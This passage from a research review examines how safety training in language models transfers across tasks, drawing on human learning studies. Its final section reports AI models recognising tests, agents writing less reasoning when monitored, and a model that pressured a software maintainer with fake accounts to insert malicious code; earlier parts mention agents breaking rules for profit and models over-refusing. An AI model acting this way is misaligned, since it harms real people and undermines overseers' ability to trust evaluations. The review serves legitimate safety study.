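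The transfer score also depends on when training stops. Maths training cut the coding score from 37.5% to about 15% in the first 20 updates, but after 80 updates the coding score had risen to 42.0%. The copy trained on code scored only 36.5% at that point, worse than with no training, so the transfer score from maths to coding would be (42.0 − 37.5) ÷ (36.5 − 37.5), or −4.5, which is meaningless. By the end of training, after 640 updates, it was a sensible 0.60. Misconduct can also change greatly with longer training. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, an agent that could profit from breaking the rules in only a quarter of its training tasks broke them in 18.8% of tests at one stage, and in 97.9% after longer training on the same mixture.

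Skill and safety rarely get equal amounts of training. Azarbal and colleagues kept their good-conduct examples to less than a quarter of the training data because developers can't cover every situation in which a model might misbehave. This is realistic, but a gap between skill and safety might then only reflect the difference in coverage.

Coding tests usually average a model's results over ordinary problems, while many safety tests search for wording that makes the model fail. Klerings and colleagues counted a failure if the model failed at least once in ten tries. By that standard, a model that solves a programming problem 90% of the time would fail it about 65% of the time, since the chance of at least one mistake in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰. Searching for failures makes sense when one harmful answer could do serious damage, but it exaggerates the gap if researchers don't search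 for failures of skill in the same way. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling a single reply to each harmful request.

Safety tests also need harmless requests to show whether a model refuses those too. *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery* found that fine-tuning models only on refusals made them refuse everything.

### Comparing skill and safety fairly

A fairer experiment would measure skill and conduct in the same tasks and give each its own transfer score. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the source task and another on the target, rewarding both copies for good work and for following the rules. They would then test both copies and the untrained model on the target and calculate

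Gap = transfer score for skill − transfer score for safety.

In an invented example, the untrained model completes 40% of the work and follows the rules in 50% of attempts. These figures are 64% and 62% after training on the source, and 80% and 90% after training on the target. The skill score is (64 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.6, and the safety score is (62 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 0.3, so the gap is 0.3. Since both scores come from the same change of task, nobody has to decide how different the two tasks are. Dividing by the gain from training on the target also puts skill and safety on a common scale.

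The coin game shows that training must vary the rules as much as it varies the work. The model also needs room to improve at both the work and following the rules, and training should continue until practice on the target has clearly helped. Researchers would need to repeat each run, because the score is unstable when direct training produces only a small gain. They should allow the same number of tries for both measures and include tasks where the agent should use a permission, so that an agent that does nothing can't count as safe.

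*Shortcuts and Boundaries* comes close to this design but didn't train copies directly on the changed tasks. Its results for the copies trained with the penalty still give minimum transfer scores, assuming direct training could at best complete all the work and eliminate all profitable violations.

| Change | Skill, at least | Safety, at least |
|---|---|---|
| New wording and limits | 0.92 | 0.90 |
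| A limit for each account | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| A different kind of task | 0.04 | 0.15 |

These figures don't clearly show that skill transferred further than safety. Both transferred well when only the task's wording or permissions changed, and there is little evidence that either transferred to a different kind of task. The safety scores are imprecise because the untrained model committed only 10, 15 and 20 profitable violations in the three tests. The instructions also listed every rule, which gave the agents an advantage that Soares doesn't assume. Learning to follow stated rules is easier than working out what the developers would have wanted.

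## Whether transfer can be predicted before training

All the transfer scores so far come from models that had already been trained and tested. A developer choosing safety examples needs to predict transfer before training, because training a copy on every candidate set and testing it in every situation would cost too much. Explanations after the fact don't help, because when refusal fails to carry over, someone can nearly always find a feature that the training examples lacked, just as Thorndike and Woodworth found an identical element for the subject who broke their pattern. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly calls most current explanations of out-of-distribution failures "post-hoc stories" and asks for theories that could have predicted the failures.

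Before training starts, a useful predictor should rank untested situations by how much training on a given set of safety examples will improve behaviour in them. It should also predict which of two kinds of training will help the other more.

### An early test of prediction

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which judge whether one response follows an instruction better than another. They tuned these models on one kind of question and tested them on another, using 69 such pairs. Some pairs went from easy questions to hard ones, and others from Python programming to American history. They hoped that results people could check would help predict how reward models behave on tasks too hard for people to judge.

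They used two measures:

Elicitation = S ÷ T

Differential elicitation = (S − Z) ÷ T

Here S is accuracy on the target after tuning on the source, T is accuracy on the target after tuning on the target itself, and Z is the accuracy of always picking the response that is more probable under the pretrained model. If S is 75%, T is 90% and Z is 60%, elicitation is 0.83, which looks like nearly complete transfer, but differential elicitation is only 0.17. The transfer score, which subtracts Z from the denominator as well, is 0.5.

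LLaMA-30B did very well by the more generous measure. After tuning on Python questions, its elicitation on American history was 87%. It did much worse on tests designed to catch particular mistakes. For example, after tuning on ordinary instructions, it preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

The simple rule's accuracy on a target had a correlation of 0.7 with the tuned model's accuracy there. The rule therefore predicts how accurate the tuned model will be, but not how much the tuning will help. The correlation would have been 1 even if tuning had left the pretrained model's preferences unchanged.

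Results from smaller models were a better guide. Across the 69 pairs, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with the 3-billion-parameter model's and 0.95 with the 13-billion-parameter model's. Clymer and colleagues caution that these models are all fairly close in size, so a small model's results may be less useful for predicting those of a model a thousand times larger.

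### Measuring how similar two values are

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, ran the most direct test so far of whether similarity predicts transfer. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four base models on one value at a time. They then compared five ways of representing a value as a list of numbers:

- **Description:** a language model converts a written description of the value into numbers that represent its meaning.
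- **Example responses:** the same conversion is applied to responses that follow the value and responses that go against it, and the method takes the average difference.
- **Internal activity:** the method subtracts the model's average activity on opposing responses from its average activity on supporting ones.
- **Weight changes:** researchers fine-tune one copy towards the value and another against it, then subtract one set of weights from the other.
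- **Gradients:** the method calculates the direction in which training would push the model's internal activity, without carrying out the training.

For any two values, with lists *u* and *v*, the researchers measured similarity by the cosine:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Swapping *u* and *v* doesn't change the cosine, so none of the five methods can predict which direction of transfer will be stronger when used this way.

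Liu and colleagues measured the actual transfer on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model's score for a value rose from its starting score, *a*, they divided the rise by the room for improvement, 1 − *a*, and if it fell, they divided the fall by *a*. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.25, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 as −0.5. Unlike the transfer score, this measure doesn't depend on how much direct training would achieve.

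Similarity between written descriptions barely predicted transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods, which used the model's internal activity, reached 0.45. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a predictor with a correlation of 0.45 correctly picks which of two pairs has more transfer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 52% for descriptions. That might help a developer decide which experiments to run first, but it couldn't replace the experiments.

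Even the 65% figure may overstate how well a developer could predict transfer. The correlation covers all pairs of values together, while a developer wants to rank the possible targets of transfer from one training set. The scenarios also force a choice between values, so a model that puts more weight on one must usually put less on another. The results would therefore barely show the effect of training that improved conduct generally, as OpenAI's training in fifteen traits seemed to. Finally, the study predicts transfer only between values, not between settings, such as from honesty in chat to honesty with tools.

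Liu and colleagues estimate that no symmetric measure could score above about 0.89 on their data, but even a ceiling that high could still leave plenty of room for real asymmetry. They got the figure by comparing the results with a version in which both directions have the same value. If that value is the average of the two directions, each result is partly compared with itself, and 0.89 fits a correlation of only about 0.58 between one direction and the other. Measurement error would account for some of that mismatch.

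### Predicting the stronger direction

One way to predict the direction of transfer might be to compare the two tasks' gradients. A task's gradient, *g*, is the direction of weight change in which the model's error on that task rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If the step size is η, one step on task A lowers the error on task B by about η(g_A · g_B). One step on B lowers the error on A by the same raw amount.

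The transfer scores are not equal, because each divides by the gain from training on the target itself:

Score from A to B ≈ (g_A · g_B) ÷ |g_B|²

Score from B to A ≈ (g_A · g_B) ÷ |g_A|²

Suppose g_A has length 2, g_B has length 1 and their cosine is 0.5. The score is then 1 from A to B but 0.25 from B to A. The task with the longer gradient is the better source, which the cosine doesn't show because it leaves out the lengths.

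Liu and colleagues compared only cosines, so their results don't test this prediction. The prediction also holds only for one very small step, while real training takes many steps, often with methods that rescale the gradient. A long gradient may simply mean that the model is currently bad at a task.

Another possible predictor is the kind of classifier that Son and colleagues trained on one type of refusal and tested on the other. Its accuracy can differ depending on which type it is trained on. The direction with higher accuracy was also the direction in which safety training transferred better when they measured transfer by refusals, but not consistently when they measured it by wrong answers avoided. Nobody had made the prediction before training, and three models are too few to establish that the method works.

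Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more accurate approach, though it requires more work beforehand. They trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users in one subject, then measured how often the models did so in others. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in trained subject)

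Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time in the trained subject should then give it about 31% of the time in the new one. If training raises the rate in the trained subject to 84%, the rate in the new subject should rise to about 54%.

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the lines without one of the models, then predicted that model's results. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery, where 1 means perfect prediction. But finding α and β requires first training models on each subject and testing them on the others. The method therefore can't rank untested subjects, though it can predict a new model's results on a pair that has already been tested.

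The lines can differ by direction. In OLMo-3-7B, the slope β was 0.82 from medicine to extreme sports and 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine. The asymmetry is probably smaller in general, because the other four models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66 from sports to medicine. The amount of unsafe advice also depends on α, so the slope alone does not measure transfer. All of these experiments trained models to behave badly, so safety training may not follow the same lines.

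For now, the best way to predict transfer is to train other models on the same source and test them on the same target. A developer who wants to know whether refusal will carry over from chat to tool use would probably learn more from a small pilot experiment than from any measure of how similar the two settings are.

### Forecasts from research on people

The human studies in earlier sections suggest predictions that researchers could write down before training a model. Each prediction needs a possible result that would count against it.

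| Finding in people | Forecast for models | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning transfers through shared elements | The number of features that a new kind of request shares with the training examples predicts the gain in refusal | The ranking does no better than chance |
| Two different stories help more than one | With the same number of examples, refusals in eight forms protect a ninth form better than refusals in one form | The varied copy is no safer on the ninth form, or also refuses more harmless requests in it |
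| A stated principle helps mainly when people have two stories | Reasons help more when the examples cover two kinds of situation | Reasons help as much with one kind |
| Extinction depends on its setting | Misconduct taught and then suppressed in chat increases in coding tasks | It doesn't increase |

For the feature forecast, someone who hasn't seen the results has to list the features, as Singley and Anderson did with their rules for text editors. Written descriptions performed poorly in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the features people find obvious may not be the ones a model uses. Researchers could use Tversky's contrast model to predict the direction of transfer if they set its weights using some pairs of tasks before trying it on others.

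Training examples can vary in different ways. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses the example of teaching a network to recognise forks. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies between familiar cases, but one with two or six lies outside them. Varying the number of tines tests the edges of the category, while varying the lighting changes something irrelevant to whether an object is a fork. In safety training, varying the wording of a harmful request is like varying the lighting, and varying the kind of decision the model faces is like varying the tines. The eight-form forecast covers only varied wording. The human studies don't give reason to expect that varying the wording would protect a model equally well against new kinds of decision.

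The forecast about principles is more specific than the claim that reasons help, for which Kutasov and colleagues already have some evidence. A test needs four copies of a model, trained on one or two kinds of situation, with or without reasons, and the same total number of examples. The forecast is that

(two kinds with reasons − two kinds without) − (one kind with reasons − one kind without)

will be greater than zero, where each term is the rate of good conduct in a new situation. An equal benefit in both cases would suggest that models use reasons differently from people.

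The forecast about suppression follows the AAB design, the strictest of the three tests for renewal. Bouton's explanation also implies that the order of training matters. If researchers teach a model good conduct first and bad conduct second, the bad conduct, not the good, should weaken in a new setting. If good conduct weakens more in both orders, something about good conduct itself must make it harder to carry over.

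### Where models differ from people

Before safety training begins, language models are trained on a vast amount of text, including refusals, arguments about ethics and stories about bad characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, early in pretraining, models form directions in their internal activity that correspond to character traits. Artificially strengthening those directions still changed the finished model's behaviour. A few safety examples may therefore strengthen a trait the model already has, and the result will depend on features that do not appear in those examples.

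This weakens the feature forecast most, because a list based on the safety examples leaves out nearly everything the model has learned. It also weakens the forecast about principles. The fortress story was more or less the students' first encounter with the idea of converging forces, while a model has probably read thousands of discussions of honesty and may need only one kind of example to connect them with its own behavior. The suppression forecast is weaker too, because the rats learned to press the lever in one box, whereas pretraining covers an enormous number of settings.

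Training also changes weights that a model uses for many other tasks, and narrow fine-tuning sometimes destroys other skills, as when Azarbal and colleagues' colouring rule collapsed for every category of word they had left out. A week of practice at marking verbs doesn't seem to do this to people, though their brains presumably share resources between tasks too. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that safety training was less durable when its examples resembled the data used for later fine-tuning. The similarity that helps safety training carry over to a task might also make that safety training easier to undo by training on the task.

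Transfer also depends on which weights are trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers of each model on unsafe medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The examples and tests were the same, so comparing medical advice with do-it-yourself advice could not have predicted the difference. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference. Shared weights therefore limit any forecast based on the tasks alone. They are a particular problem for the suppression forecast, which assumes that the model retains what it learned first, since later training may overwrite it.

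Models also practise far more than most people in these experiments. Gick and Holyoak's students read a story once, while developers often train models on thousands of examples, sometimes several times over. A model may therefore learn from examples alone what a student would need a principle to understand. Li and colleagues found something like this in Qwen3, where enough examples removed the advantage of documents that explained the rules. Repeating one form many times might also make a model learn it more rigidly, in which case variety would matter more for models than for people.

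Repetition may matter less for how far a lesson spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues found that longer training made unsafe advice more common in both the trained subject and the others, while the relationship between the two rates stayed mostly the same. This offers some reassurance about applying studies of brief learning to models, although the finding comes from training models to behave badly.

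### When a model suspects a test

Any of these forecasts could appear to succeed because a model has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of runs when it suspects a test and 50% when it doesn't. Before safety training it suspects a test in 20% of runs, so it behaves well in 59% overall. If training makes it suspect a test in 80% of runs and changes nothing else, it behaves well in 86% overall. The 27-point gain looks like transfer, but the model would behave no better in real use, where it has no reason to suspect a test.

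Suspicion of being tested is already common among recent models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

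A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently, a distinction that forum writer cheema draws in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

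A model's belief that it is being tested can accompany very bad behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model can therefore use the belief that it is in a test as an excuse, and a test may make a model look either worse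 or better than it would be elsewhere.

Newer models behaved better in this kind of situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference. Behaviour scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Psychologists have a similar problem with demand effects, in which people guess what an experiment is about and adjust their behaviour to fit. One remedy is to hide the purpose, as Gick and Holyoak did by presenting their stories as a memory test. Another is to hide the measurement, as Hartshorne and May did with their numbered boxes. A control group also helps if its members are as suspicious as the trained group, because suspicion then raises both groups' scores.

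That last remedy can fail with language models, because a copy trained on thousands of invented temptations has had far more practice at spotting them than the untrained copy. People in experiments rarely get nearly this much practice.

With models, researchers can run the same copy many times and change only the signs of a test. They could give trained and untrained copies matching tasks, some with artificial details and some built from records of real work, and check how often each copy suspects a test. If the trained copy behaves better by just as large a margin on tasks where neither copy suspects a test, recognizing tests doesn't explain the difference. If it behaves better only on the artificial tasks, the training has mostly taught it when to behave well.
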